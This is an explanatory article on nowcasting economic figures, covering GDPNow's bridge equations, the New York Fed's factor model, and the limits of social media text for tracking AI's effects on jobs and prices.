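# Nowcasting the economy from social media text, and what it offers for tracking AI's effects on jobs and prices

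## What nowcasting is and why AI's economic effects are hard to nowcast

Nowcasting is the estimation of an economic figure for the present or very recent past, before a statistical agency publishes the official number. Economists borrowed the term, a blend of "now" and "forecasting", from meteorology. *Nowcasting with Daily Data* (Modugno, Reichlin and colleagues, 2012) explains that a weather forecaster knows today's weather and only has to predict tomorrow's, while an economist has to forecast the present and even the recent past. Central banks are the main users, because they set interest rates with only partial knowledge of the current state of the economy.

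Most nowcasts draw on other official statistics, business surveys and financial prices. Researchers have also tried social media posts, which arrive by the minute and in which people mention losing a job or paying more for food. That speed makes posts attractive for tracking the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on jobs and prices as they happen. How useful posts are for this depends partly on how well they have predicted ordinary statistics. AI also poses its own difficulty, because no official figure measures its effects.

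### Why official figures come late

A statistical agency has to wait for the period to end, collect answers from employers or households, check them, and adjust for seasonal patterns. The US payroll survey, for example, covers the week that includes the 12th of the month, and its report typically comes out on the third Friday after that week ends, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES News Release Dates* (2026). For November 2026, the week ended on the 14th and the report came out on 4 December, four days after the end of the month but twenty days after the end of the week that employers described. An employee laid off on 16 November is still counted in the November figure and drops out only in December's, which the Bureau publishes in January.

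Gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy, takes longer because it covers a whole quarter and combines many sources. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis released its *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) with a list of the assumptions behind the estimate. Euro area unemployment figures take longer still. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, published October's rate on 2 December in *Euro area unemployment at 6.6%* (2026). For inflation, Eurostat first issues a quick "flash" estimate. November's appeared a day after the month ended, according to Xinhua's *Eurozone inflation falls to 3.7 pct in November* (2026), whereas October's full figure, in Eurostat's *Annual inflation up to 4.0% in the euro area* (2026), took eighteen days. The United States also publishes initial claims, a weekly count of new applications for unemployment insurance. It stood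 at 181,000 in the last full week of November, according to ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026). The table adds US consumer prices from the December calendar of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026).

| Figure | Period | Publication date | Days after the period ended | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US initial claims | Week to 28 November 2026 | 3 December | 5 | ABC News |
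| US payrolls | November 2026 | 4 December | 4 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| US consumer prices | November 2026 | 10 December (scheduled) | 10 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| US GDP, advance estimate | Third quarter 2026 | 29 October | 29 | Bureau of Economic Analysis |
| Euro-area inflation, flash estimate | November 2026 | 1 December | 1 | Xinhua |
| Euro-area inflation, full figure | October 2026 | 18 November | 18 | Eurostat |
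| Euro-area unemployment | October 2026 | 2 December | 32 | Eurostat |

These delays can grow longer, as they did after the federal government shutdown in autumn 2025, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) scheduled November's payroll figures for 16 December and November's consumer prices for 18 December. Detailed figures also take much longer to appear than headline figures. US job counts by county for the second quarter of 2026 came out on 2 December, five months after the quarter ended.

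The publication lags in the table also limit what a daily text indicator can add. A full month of posts is available only a day before the flash estimate of euro-area inflation, so the posts help mainly while the month is still running. For euro-area unemployment, the posts would be available a month before the official figure.

### The terms, with the November 2026 jobs report as the example

The *target* of a *nowcast* is the official figure it tries to anticipate. At the start of December 2026, many economists were trying to anticipate the change in US payrolls in November, and they expected a gain of about 90,000 jobs. The Bureau reported a loss of 6,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), so a nowcast of 90,000 was off by 96,000. The *publication lag* is the time between the end of the period and the first official figure for it,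 which was four days in this case.

Because lags differ, a dataset of many series has an uneven end, which economists call the *ragged edge*. On the evening of 3 December an analyst had initial claims up to 28 November, payrolls and consumer prices up to October, and GDP only up to September. The main survey of the field, by Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues (2013), in *Now-casting and the real-time data flow*, gives the formal version. A nowcast is the expected value of the target given everything available at a certain moment:

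```
nowcast = E[ yₜ | Ωᵥ ]
```

Here yₜ is the target for period t, and Ωᵥ is the set of data available at release v. Tₙ(v) is the last period for which series n has a value in Ωᵥ, and the edge is ragged when Tₙ(v) differs across series. The period t stays fixed, say at the third quarter, while v advances with every release, so one quarter gets a sequence of nowcasts.

A *vintage* is a dataset as it stood on a given date. US GDP growth for the third quarter of 2026 is 3.4% (at an annual rate) in a dataset saved on 29 October, but 4.3% in one saved after the Bureau of Economic Analysis published *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) in November. A nowcast of 4.0% misses the earlier number by 0.6 points and the later one by 0.3, so a researcher has to decide beforehand which number to score against.

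Vintages matter just as much for a model's inputs. Testing a model on today's corrected data gives it information that no one had at the time. Economics Observatory's 2020 review, *Can textual analysis be used to track the economy during the pandemic?*, describes two early studies which found that Google search data improved forecasts of retail sales, unemployment and tourism. When later researchers used only the data available on the day of each forecast, the search data still improved the forecasts of unemployment, but not those of retail sales or tourism.

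An *out-of-sample test* scores a model on periods whose outcomes no one used to build or choose it, for instance by fitting it on data up to 2022 and scoring it on 2023 to 2025. The strictest tests run live, before the official figure is published. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate each of sixteen US figures every hour until its official release, so the models could not have looked up or memorised the answer.

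A *benchmark model* is a simple forecast that a new indicator has to improve on, such as the assumption that next month's unemployment rate will equal this month's. Zhao and colleagues used a somewhat better benchmark, an ARIMA model, which extrapolates a series from its own past values and past errors. How useful an indicator appears depends heavily on the benchmark and on how far ahead the forecast looks. Bańbura and colleagues report that GDP forecasts beat a naive assumption of constant growth by a substantial margin only at very short horizons, above all for the current quarter, when some of the quarter's data are already available.

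### How to read a relative RMSFE

The usual measure of a nowcast's typical miss is the *root mean squared forecast error*, or RMSFE. With e₁ to eₙ as the misses in n periods:

```
RMSFE = √( (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n )
```

Suppose a benchmark misses payrolls by 100,000 jobs in each of four months, which gives it an RMSFE of 100,000, and a nowcast misses by 85,000 each time. The relative RMSFE is 85,000 divided by 100,000, or 0.85, which means the nowcast's errors are 15% smaller than the benchmark's. A value of 1 means no improvement, and 1.10 means the nowcast's errors are 10% larger.

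The ratio doesn't show how errors are spread across months. A nowcast that is exactly right for three months and wrong by 170,000 in the fourth also scores 0.85, because squaring gives large misses extra weight (170,000² divided by 4 is 85,000²). If a recession starts in the fourth month, that nowcast failed when its users most needed it. The ratio also doesn't show whether the improvement is big enough to matter. If the benchmark for an unemployment rate typically misses by 0.1 points, a relative RMSFE of 0.85 means the typical miss is 0.015 points smaller, while agencies publish the rate to one decimal place. Four months are also far too few to tell a real 15% improvement from luck.

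### Why a daily text signal is noisy

Daily data do not always improve a nowcast. Bańbura and colleagues built a daily model of US GDP and found that daily financial prices did not make it more precise, while monthly business surveys did, especially early in the quarter. Text has a somewhat better record in the Economics Observatory review, which describes a daily index of the Norwegian economy, built from the country's leading business newspaper, that was competitive with the central bank's best models. However, social media platforms lack a newspaper's editors and fairly steady output.

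One problem is that few posts are relevant, which makes daily counts noisy. Suppose 40 people a day write on a platform that they have lost their job (the numbers here and in the next two paragraphs are invented for illustration). Chance would typically move that count by about the square root of 40, roughly 6 posts, or 16%, while a 5% rise in layoffs would add only 2 posts. Averaging over longer periods helps slowly. Between one 30-day month and the next, the same 5% rise would add 60 posts to a base of 1,200, and chance would typically move the difference by about 50. Posts also prompt other posts, which makes the real noise worse. An indicator that needs several months of averaging can't show how layoffs change from day to day.

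The mix of people who post also changes. If younger users mention job loss at twice the rate of older ones, and their share of users grows from 50% to 70%, the overall rate rises by about 13% even if neither group's rate changes.

Software that sorts posts will also misread jokes, song lyrics and remarks about someone else's job. When the event is rare, false reports can outnumber true ones even if the error rate is small. If 100 of 100,000 posts report a real job loss, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest returns 90 true reports and 999 false ones. Word lists made for another field can also misclassify posts. The Economics Observatory review notes that a general dictionary may count "liability", "tax" and "cost" as negative, though they need not be in a financial text.

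Finally, people write about the news. On Thursday 3 December 2026, Americans could read that new unemployment claims had fallen to their lowest since 1969, and on Friday that the country had lost jobs in November. An index of the mood of posts about work could easily swing between those two days, though the labour market can hardly have changed overnight. Posts that react to an official figure also come too late to help predict it. According to research that the review cites, newspapers report different topics in normal times but converge on the same ones in times of stress. Ten thousand posts about one company's layoffs are then closer to one independent observation than to ten thousand.

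### Anticipating a total and estimating AI's share of it

All the measures above depend on a figure eventually being published. Figures for the unemployment rate and consumer prices come out every month, so researchers can check each nowcast against the release, drop the indicators that fail, and notice when a good one stops working.

Those totals don't isolate AI's effect. Its effect on employment is the number of jobs that exist minus the number that would have existed without AI. Agencies estimate the first number, but no survey can count the second because it is hypothetical, and no agency publishes the difference. None of the fourteen releases on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' December 2026 calendar measures jobs lost or gained because of AI.

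Agencies break their totals down by category, not by cause. Of the euro area's 4.0% inflation in October 2026, Eurostat assigned 1.89 percentage points to energy, 1.55 to services, 0.30 to industrial goods other than energy and 0.29 to food, alcohol and tobacco. These parts add up to the total, apart from rounding, because every purchase falls into one category. A single cause, however, can affect several categories. AI might raise prices in one and lower them in another, and the published breakdown would not separate its influence from that of wages, taxes or a war.

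The November payroll report has the same gap. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, credits heavy investment in AI with helping manufacturers to add 13,000 jobs. That may well be right, but the 13,000 is a count of factory jobs, and AI's contribution is the reporter's inference. The total, a loss of 6,000 jobs, could equally mean that AI removed 20,000 jobs while everything else added 14,000, or that AI added 10,000 while everything else removed 16,000. People disagreed about what explained the figures even when AI wasn't being considered. Rainey noted that unemployment had fallen for the wrong reason, because people had left the labour force, while one economist he quotes called the report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wanted work already had it.

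AI's contribution to GDP growth depends partly on the accounting. The economist James Hamilton wrote in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that AI investment continued to make a big contribution to growth, but that the net contribution was more modest because much of the money was spent on imported goods. Both the big contribution and the more modest net one are consistent with the published growth figure of 3.4%.

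Predicting a total accurately is therefore no evidence that an indicator has measured AI's share correctly. Suppose two text indicators both correctly estimate the unemployment rate at 4.0%, but one attributes 0.1 percentage points of it to AI and the other 0.5. Both have an RMSFE of zero, and next month's release will not show which attribution is right.

Some people post that they lost their job because of AI. They know firsthand that they lost the job, but they may only have heard or guessed that AI was the reason. Identifying AI as the cause of a job loss is called *AI attribution*, and even a classifier that reads every post correctly depends on the writer's judgment for it. Posts about lost jobs also leave out jobs that employers never created. In late 2026, US layoffs were very low while hiring had stalled. If AI reduces employment mainly because employers open fewer vacancies, a count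 of people who say they were dismissed will miss most of the effect.

Economists have already built a text indicator for something with no official measure, economic policy uncertainty. The index, which the Economics Observatory review describes, is the proportion of newspaper articles that contain words about the economy, policy and uncertainty. To test it, the economists looked at what happened after it rose, and found that investment and employment fell. An index of AI's effects could be tested similarly, for example by checking whether jobs later decline in the occupations where it shows the most losses. Such a decline would be evidence that the index tracks something, but it would not show how many jobs were lost to AI, and a slump in those occupations for some other reason could produce the same result.

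## The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow and bridge equations

Official statistics report GDP growth every quarter, but not AI's share of it. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, one of the twelve regional banks of the US central bank, has published estimates of GDP growth since July 2014 using GDPNow, a model built by its economist Patrick Higgins. The bank updates the estimate six or seven times a month as new statistics come out, and according to the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* page, no one adjusts the result by judgement. The bank keeps the code private but publishes the data and coefficients behind each estimate, so outsiders can trace how a monthly construction figure, for example, feeds into the nowcast of GDP growth.

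### How GDPNow builds up GDP growth

The Bureau of Economic Analysis builds GDP from components, and GDPNow imitates this procedure. It forecasts 13 components, including consumer spending on goods, homebuilding, goods imports and the change in business inventories, and combines the forecasts using the Bureau's own weighting formulas. For most components, it starts from monthly statistics the Bureau also uses, such as retail sales or construction spending, which is partly why these statistics track the components closely. *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times* (Higgins, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.97 since 1985 between business investment in structures, excluding mines and wells, and the monthly construction data used to estimate it.

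A *bridge equation* is a regression that links a quarterly figure to a monthly indicator averaged over the quarter. Usually a month or two of the indicator is still missing, so the method has two steps: forecast the missing months, then average over the quarter and apply the regression. With only the third month missing:

```
Step 1:  ĝ₃ = a + b·f₃ + ρ₁g₂ + ρ₂g₁ + ρ₃g₀ + ρ₄g₋₁
Step 2:  ŷ  = α + β·G,   where G = 400 · ln( X̄ₜ / X̄ₜ₋₁ )
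```

In step 1, g is the indicator's monthly growth, and ĝ₃ is the forecast for the missing month. The forecast depends on growth in the previous four months and on f₃, a single number that summarises the economy's momentum that month. A dynamic factor model extracts f from many monthly series, including payrolls and industrial production. GDPNow uses the factor only to fill such gaps, whereas the New York Fed's model estimates GDP from it directly, according to the Atlanta Fed's *What Is GDPNow?*. In step 2, X̄ₜ is the indicator's average over the current quarter, X̄ₜ₋₁ is its average over the previous quarter, and G is the annualised percentage growth between them. The output ŷ is the forecast growth of the GDP component. If the indicator matched the component perfectly, α would be 0 and β would be 1.

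### An example with one missing month

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an index of construction spending was 101, 100 and 99 in April, May and June, an average of 100. It was 98 in July and 97 in August, and step 1 gives a forecast of 96 for September. The third-quarter average is then 97, and G is 400 × ln(0.97), or −12.2. *Some Background on GDPNow* (Higgins, 2019) gives α = 0.45 and β = 0.96. The bridge equation is then 0.45 + 0.96 × (−12.2), which forecasts that investment in structures will fall at an annual rate of about 11.2%. If September comes in at 99 instead of 96, the forecast becomes −7.3%, so an error of three index points in one month changes the forecast by almost four percentage points.

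Higgins's own example, from 9 October 2019, had the same pattern of known and missing months. The factor for September was −0.22, which led to a forecast that construction spending would fall at an annual rate of 2.0% that month. For the quarter, G was −13.3, and the bridge equation gave −12.4%. Adding oil wells and mines brought the forecast for all business structures to −13.5%. GDPNow then averages this kind of result with a second forecast, which uses only past quarterly GDP data. The second forecast was −2.4% and had a weight of 6%, so the final figure was −12.8%. Structures make up about 3% of GDP, so the fall took 0.38 percentage points off a GDP nowcast of 1.7%.

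The weights depend on how accurate each forecast has been in the past, and they change as data arrive. For structures, the bridge equation's weight rose from 0.21 on 31 July 2025 to 0.88 on 3 October. For federal spending, whose monthly data match the GDP component less well, the weight rose only from 0.07 to 0.38 over the same period. Some indicators are only indirect measures of a component. For investment in intellectual property, which includes software, GDPNow uses employment in related industries.

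Step 1 is also why a jobs report can change an estimate of output. On 4 December 2026, after the report of 6,000 lost jobs, the nowcast for the fourth quarter fell from 2.7% to 1.8% (Atlanta Fed, 2026). Forecast growth in consumer spending fell from 2.9% to 2.1%, although the report contains no spending figures. Payrolls are an input to the factor, which is used to estimate the missing months of almost every other series. Three days earlier, a survey of manufacturers and new construction figures had raised the nowcast from 1.9% to 3.1%.

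### The track record

From the third quarter of 2011 to the second quarter of 2025, the final nowcast missed the first official figure by 0.77 percentage points on average. Its RMSFE was 1.17, about one and a half times the average miss. For errors that follow a bell curve the ratio is about 1.25, so a few very large misses account for much of the RMSFE. Higgins gives the average miss at two distances from the release, alongside that of Blue Chip, a monthly survey of about 50 professional forecasters:

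| Quarters covered | GDPNow, 20 days before | GDPNow, final nowcast | Blue Chip, 20 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 Q2 to 2019 Q4 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 2021 Q1 to 2025 Q2 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 1.12 |

The figures are average absolute errors in percentage points of annualised growth. They exclude seven quarters in the first period and one in the second, mostly because annual revisions to GDP made the components hard to compare. Higgins (2025) reports in *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter* that the earliest estimates of a quarter, made 80 days ahead, were about as accurate before the pandemic as estimates made 20 days ahead have been since 2021. That puts the average error of those early pre-pandemic estimates near 0.6 points.

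An average miss of 0.65 points is small given how much growth varied after 2020. Always guessing the period's average would have produced an average miss of roughly 1.7 points. But the final nowcast was no more accurate than the one made 20 days earlier, despite more data and better forecasts of most components. Higgins attributes this partly to luck, because errors in the components happened to offset each other. The same luck explains much of GDPNow's lead over Blue Chip since 2021, as the two were about equally accurate on the components. The Atlanta Fed sees no compelling evidence that its model beats professional forecasters. In Higgins (2014), the paper that introduced GDPNow, the model's real-time estimates since 2011 were slightly less accurate than Blue Chip's.

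Other ways of combining the same monthly data may not help much. Smith (2016), in *Nowcasting UK GDP during the Depression*, compared bridge equations, factor models and regressions that mix data frequencies, using the data available at each date, and found little difference between them. Forecasters who share a source of information also tend to make similar errors. GDPNow's final nowcast for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the average forecast in a Reuters survey were both 3.0%, but the first official figure was 1.4%, according to investingLive's *Atlanta Fed GDP Now growth estimate for the 1st quarter* (2026).

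### Gold imports in early 2025

On 26 February 2025, GDPNow estimated first-quarter growth at 2.3%. Two days later, after an advance report on January's foreign trade showed a surge in imports, it estimated a contraction of 1.5%. GDP counts only domestic production, so the model subtracts imports from spending.

Much of the surge was gold. Pendered (2025) recounts in *GDPNow* that owners were moving bars from foreign vaults to American ones before possible tariffs. The rise in gold imports, from $13.2 billion in December to $32.6 billion in January, accounted for 60% of the widening in the goods trade deficit. GDPNow treated the bars as goods imported for use in the economy. The advance report didn't show the problem because it includes gold bars in "industrial supplies and materials" without listing them separately. The detailed figures came out on 6 March, and that day the bank began publishing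 a second, gold-adjusted estimate, which excludes gold from exports and imports. The table gives selected estimates from the Atlanta Fed (2025), in percent at an annual rate.

| Date in 2025 | Standard GDPNow | Gold-adjusted GDPNow |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 2.9 | |
| 26 February | 2.3 | |
| 28 February | −1.5 | |
| 3 March | −2.8 | |
| 12 March | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 April | −3.7 | −1.4 |
| 24 April | −2.5 | −0.4 |
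| 29 April (final) | −2.7 | −1.5 |

On 30 April the Bureau of Economic Analysis reported that GDP had contracted by 0.3%. The standard model had missed that figure by 2.4 points, its largest final miss since 2020, and the gold-adjusted model had missed it by 1.2. Later revisions took the official figure to −0.6%. Gold was only one reason the nowcast had fallen. Between the first nowcast and 28 February, net exports took 3.3 points off the estimate, and weaker consumer spending took off another 1.2.

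Private forecasters had doubted the model early. According to Calculated Risk's *Q1 GDP Tracking* (2025), Goldman Sachs estimated growth of 1.3% and Bank of America 1.9% in the first week of March, when GDPNow showed −2.4%. The forecasters were right about the gold, but their estimates were 1.6 and 2.2 points too high. GDPNow's gold-adjusted estimate of 12 March was off by 0.7 points.

That estimate was even closer on 24 April, within 0.1 points of the official figure. The gold-adjusted model then forecast that net exports would take 2.85 points off growth and inventories would add 0.19. In the official figures, net exports took off 4.83 points and inventories added 2.25. Each forecast was wrong by about two points, and the errors cancelled out. On 29 April new trade data brought the net exports forecast much closer to the official figure, but the estimate of total growth got worse. This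 is an example of the previous section's point about totals and shares. Anyone can find these offsetting errors because the Bureau publishes the components. An index of AI's effect on jobs could contain errors just as large, with no official release to reveal them.

The inventory error had a separate cause. Companies had imported large amounts of medicines in March, and these barely showed up in the monthly inventory figures that GDPNow uses. The Bureau made an adjustment that the model could not predict, and Higgins estimates that it added roughly one percentage point to first-quarter growth. The error then carried over into the second quarter, because growth in one quarter depends on inventories in the quarter before. When GDPNow adopted the Bureau's inventory figure on 27 June, the correction lowered its estimate of second-quarter growth by about 1.1 points.

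### When the link between indicator and target changes

The import figures for January 2025 were accurate, but their implications for GDP had changed. Gold imports had typically been $1 billion to $4 billion a month, so a regression on past data could treat a rise in imports of industrial supplies as a rise in materials that businesses would use. Testing the regression on earlier quarters would not have revealed the change.

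Data outside the model gave warning of the surge in gold imports. Higgins (2025), in *The Switch*, notes that Swiss gold exports to the United States jumped from under $400 million a month in early 2024 to $17.2 billion in January 2025. Switzerland often publishes these figures a week to ten days before the advance US trade report. Higgins left them out because they do not come from the US government, and instead discarded all the advance figures for industrial supplies, which makes the estimate less timely. An indicator built from posts will also need checks against outside data, since a jump in posts about layoffs could come from a change in the platform's software.

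The Atlanta Fed's rule is not to change GDPNow's code during a quarter, and it had broken that rule only once before, in the pandemic. When it adjusted the model for gold, it kept the old version running alongside the new one until the official GDP figure was due, so that readers could compare them. The gold-adjusted version became the standard on 30 April.

The repair does make the record look slightly better, however. When Higgins calculated an average miss of 0.65 points for the 17 quarters up to early 2025, he used the gold-adjusted estimate for the last quarter. With the standard model's estimate, the average would be about 0.72. The gold-adjusted model also wasn't truly tested out of sample that quarter, because Higgins designed it after seeing the old one go wrong. A text indicator could build up an impressive record in the same way if its owners repaired it after every odd month and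 then scored only the repaired version.

### What a daily text series would need

GDPNow depends on agencies publishing their data. When the US government shut down in October 2025, a construction report was not published, and the Atlanta Fed planned to skip updates if no monthly data came out, according to investingLive's *Atlanta Fed GDPNow Q3 estimate 3.8% vs 3.9% prior* (2025). Social media posts would have kept coming, and they would also leave less to forecast in step 1. By 20 November, an analyst would have twenty days of posts and would need to forecast only the remaining ten, or could run a regression on the daily data directly.

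A bridge equation, though, needs the series' monthly average to measure the same thing every month. If the rate of posts about job loss rises only because the platform's users are getting younger, the equation would, as with the gold, turn a correct count into a wrong forecast, in this case of more job losses. An analyst would have to reweight the posts by age, or at least track who is posting.

The series also needs a long history. The correlation of 0.97 for structures is based on 162 quarters. A series of posts about AI and jobs that began in January 2023 had only 15 quarters by the end of September 2026, so an estimate of β from it would be more than three times as uncertain as one from 162 quarters, other things being equal. A monthly target such as payrolls would give 45 observations, though neighbouring months are often too similar to count as separate evidence.

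Finally, a bridge equation needs official figures for the quantity it predicts, because α, β and the weights that limit the influence of a poor indicator all come from a regression on those figures. No such figures exist for jobs lost to AI. An analyst could still put posts about AI layoffs into a bridge equation for total payrolls, and β would measure how payrolls have moved when such posts became more common. But if people blame AI more often whenever layoffs of any kind increase, β would be far from zero even if no one had lost a job to AI.

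## The New York Fed Staff Nowcast and dynamic factor models

GDPNow uses separate bridge equations for most components of GDP. A single regression on every indicator would need more data than exist. Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas (2020), in *Machine Learning Time Series Regressions With an Application to Nowcasting*, calculate that a regression on 35 monthly indicators, each with a year of past values, would have 420 coefficients, while the United States has fewer than 300 quarterly GDP figures since the Second World War.

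A *dynamic factor model* needs far fewer coefficients. It assumes that many series move together because a few unobserved forces, called factors, drive them. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has used such a model for its weekly Staff Nowcast of GDP growth, which it introduced in *Just Released* (2016) on its blog, Liberty Street Economics. The same method can combine a noisy signal from social media with better data if the analyst knows how noisy the signal is and where its errors come from.

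### The two equations

With a single factor, the model is:

```
xᵢₜ = μᵢ + λᵢ·fₜ + eᵢₜ
fₜ  = φ·fₜ₋₁ + uₜ
```

In the first equation, xᵢₜ is the value of series i in month t and μᵢ is its average. The factor fₜ has no i because all the series share it. The loading λᵢ measures how strongly series i responds to the factor, and eᵢₜ is noise specific to that series. If payrolls have a loading of 50,000, a factor of −1 corresponds to job growth 50,000 below average. A recession would show up in f, while a strike at one large employer would show up in e. In the second equation, the factor equals a share φ of last month's value plus a new shock, uₜ.

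This monthly model treats quarterly GDP as a monthly series with two of every three values missing. GDP growth in a quarter is approximately a weighted sum of five months' growth, with weights in the proportions 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. The first month of the quarter has the largest weight because growth in that month raises output in all three months of the quarter.

The use of dynamic factor models for nowcasting goes back to *Nowcasting* (Giannone, Reichlin and Small, 2007), which summarised about 200 US series with two factors. Giannone and colleagues estimated the model in two steps. They first estimated the loadings using data only up to the last month for which every series had a value. They then ran the Kalman filter over the whole dataset, including the latest months, where some values were missing. According to Bańbura and colleagues, the Federal Reserve Board began a project to use the model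 in 2003, and the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund later built their own versions.

### How the Kalman filter handles the ragged edge

The Kalman filter alternates between predicting the data and correcting the prediction. In an invented example, the October estimate of the factor is −0.5, with an error variance of 0.10, φ is 0.8 and the variance of u is 0.136. On 1 December an analyst has a business survey for November but no payroll figure.

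1. Predict the factor. Its expected value for November is 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4. The error variance rises to 0.8² × 0.10 + 0.136 = 0.20, because another month of shocks has passed.
2. Predict every series. The survey has a loading of 2, so its expected value is 0.8 points below its average. With a loading of 50,000, expected job growth is 20,000 below average.
3. Compare the prediction with the release. The survey comes in 1.8 points below average, which is 1.0 lower than predicted.
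4. Correct the factor. The weight on the surprise is λP / (λ²P + R), where P is the factor's error variance (0.20) and R is the variance of the survey's own noise, here 0.80. The weight is 0.25, so the factor falls to −0.65, and its error variance goes back down to 0.10.
5. Skip what is missing. Giannone and colleagues treat an unpublished figure as a reading with infinite noise. With R infinite, the weight in step 4 is zero, so the missing payroll figure doesn't affect the factor. The lower factor does change the payroll forecast, from 20,000 below average to 32,500 below.

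When the payroll report comes out on 4 December, the filter repeats steps 3 and 4 with the actual figure. It can also handle a text series that started late by treating every earlier month as missing, but a short history still leaves the loading uncertain.

How early a figure arrives can matter more than how closely it is related to GDP. Giannone and colleagues tested their model on data from 1995 to 2004, imitating publication lags but using figures as revised by March 2005. The group of releases that reduced uncertainty most included the Philadelphia Fed's business survey, the first data about the current month. Industrial production, a direct measure of output, added nothing because other data had supplied the same information earlier. The factor model was less accurate than an assumption of constant growth in the first month of a quarter, and became more accurate only with the jobs report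 published in the second month. If a text signal can help a GDP nowcast, it is most likely to do so in the first month.

### Adding a text signal to an existing estimate

The same rule applies when an analyst combines two estimates of one number. Suppose existing data put unemployment at 4.4% with a typical error of 0.1 percentage points, and a model based on posts puts it at 4.8% with a typical error of 0.3. The weight on the text signal depends on the squared errors:

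```
weight       = 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1
new estimate = 4.4 + 0.1 × (4.8 − 4.4) = 4.44
```

The text signal moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 4.8%, and the typical error falls from 0.1 to 0.095. Rounded to one decimal place, the estimate is still 4.4%. If the existing data were as inaccurate as the posts, the text signal's weight would be 0.5 and the new estimate would be 4.6%.

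The accuracy of the calculation depends on the error of 0.3, which an analyst would normally get by comparing past text signals with official unemployment figures. With an error of 0.15, the weight would rise to 0.31 and the estimate to 4.52%.

### When posts repeat the news

The weight of 0.1 also assumes that the two estimates have independent errors. If their errors are related, with covariance c, the best weight on the text signal is:

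```
weight = (0.1² − c) / (0.1² + 0.3² − 2c)
```

If people write about unemployment because they have read a news story based on the existing estimate, the text signal equals that estimate plus random noise. Its typical error can still be 0.3, but it contains the whole error of the existing estimate, so c is 0.01 and the best weight is zero. The text reading of 4.8% differs from the existing estimate only because of the noise. An analyst who assumes independence would still move the estimate to 4.44% and report a smaller error, even though the true error would have grown slightly, to 0.104.

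Several signals that repeat one another do more damage. Suppose ten text indicators from different platforms all read 4.8%, each with a typical error of 0.3. If their errors were independent, their average should get a weight of 0.53, and the estimate would become 4.61% with a typical error of 0.07. If all ten instead share the same error because their users read the same story, they provide no more information than one indicator, and the right estimate is still 4.44%. Treating them as independent would raise the true typical error to 0.16, which is worse than ignoring the posts.

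McAlinn (2018), in *Dynamic Mixed Frequency Synthesis for Economic Nowcasting*, warns that weighting sources by their individual accuracy, without considering how they depend on one another, often gives incorrect weights. His method estimates these dependencies and lets them change over time, and it outperformed several standard methods of nowcasting US GDP. Large factor models are partly protected from this problem because the noise in individual series tends to average out, provided it is mostly unrelated across series.

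The New York Fed already deals with a milder version of the problem in business surveys, whose respondents may share a mood that output doesn't reflect. Every series in its model responds to a global factor, but surveys also share a "soft" factor. An analyst could add a similar factor for text indicators, so that a jump in posts with no counterpart in other data would mostly affect that factor and not the estimate of the economy. Separating the text factor from the global one would require enough history, including some jumps in posts that proved to be false alarms.

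### Tracing each change to a release

Because a factor model predicts every input as well as GDP, an analyst can work out how much each release changed the nowcast. Bańbura and colleagues set out the formula, which adds up over all the figures released:

```
revision = Σ weightⱼ × (released valueⱼ − expected valueⱼ)
```

They call the difference in brackets the *news*. In the unemployment example, the news was 0.4 points, the weight was 0.1 and the revision was 0.04. A bad figure causes no revision if the model predicted it exactly. In the Kalman filter example, job growth 32,500 below average would leave the factor unchanged.

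The New York Fed's *Nowcasting Report* of 8 September 2017 put third-quarter growth at 2.1%. A week later the bank cut the nowcast to 1.3%, mainly because industrial production was unexpectedly low and, to a lesser extent, because of retail sales. It added that Hurricane Harvey explained part of the decline in manufacturing, and that its automated model had probably overestimated the damage to growth. Readers could discount the cut if they knew which data release was responsible for it.

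A revision can be traced to its source and still be wrong. The bank later calculated what a newer version of its model would have shown during the 2008 financial crisis. On 10 October, the nowcast for the fourth quarter would have risen to a peak of 2.7%, helped by lower import prices than the model had predicted. The first official figure for that quarter was −3.8%. Low import prices usually go with good news for growth, but prices can also fall because demand is collapsing.

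The nowcast moves when new figures arrive, but also when older data are revised or the model's parameters are re-estimated. The last two accounted for about 24% of its movement in 2021 and 2022, compared with about 16% in 2017 to 2019, according to *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023). A text index would need to report similar changes separately, such as those caused by deleted posts or a new version of the software that classifies posts. An index of AI's effects could adopt this kind of breakdown directly, because it doesn't require an official figure for those effects.

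### Why the bank suspended the nowcast

The New York Fed kept publishing its nowcast through the first year and a half of the pandemic, then stopped in September 2021. In a notice quoted in SWF Institute's *FRBNY Suspends Nowcast Reporting Due to Volatility in Data*, the bank said it would work on "methodological improvements". Extreme data had made the model hard to estimate. In April 2020, US payrolls fell by 20.2 million. Standard estimation methods square deviations, so a monthly change a hundred times the usual size counts as much as ten thousand usual ones. A few months of 2020 could outweigh decades of ordinary data in the model's estimates of how the series relate to each other.

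The bank relaunched the nowcast on 8 September 2023, with updates every Friday. The new model has 35 series and lets the size of the shocks change. For the noise in one series, leaving out the part that carries over from the month before:

```
eₜ     = σₜ · sₜ · εₜ
ln σ²ₜ = ln σ²ₜ₋₁ + γ·υₜ
```

Here εₜ and υₜ are ordinary random shocks. The volatility σₜ drifts gradually, so a series can become noisier for years. The outlier term sₜ is 1 in almost every month, but can jump to between 2 and 5 for a single extreme reading. The factors have their own volatilities and outliers. Hong (2026), in *How Should We Model Outliers in Nowcasting?*, contrasts this approach with a common alternative, drawing all shocks from a distribution with fatter tails.

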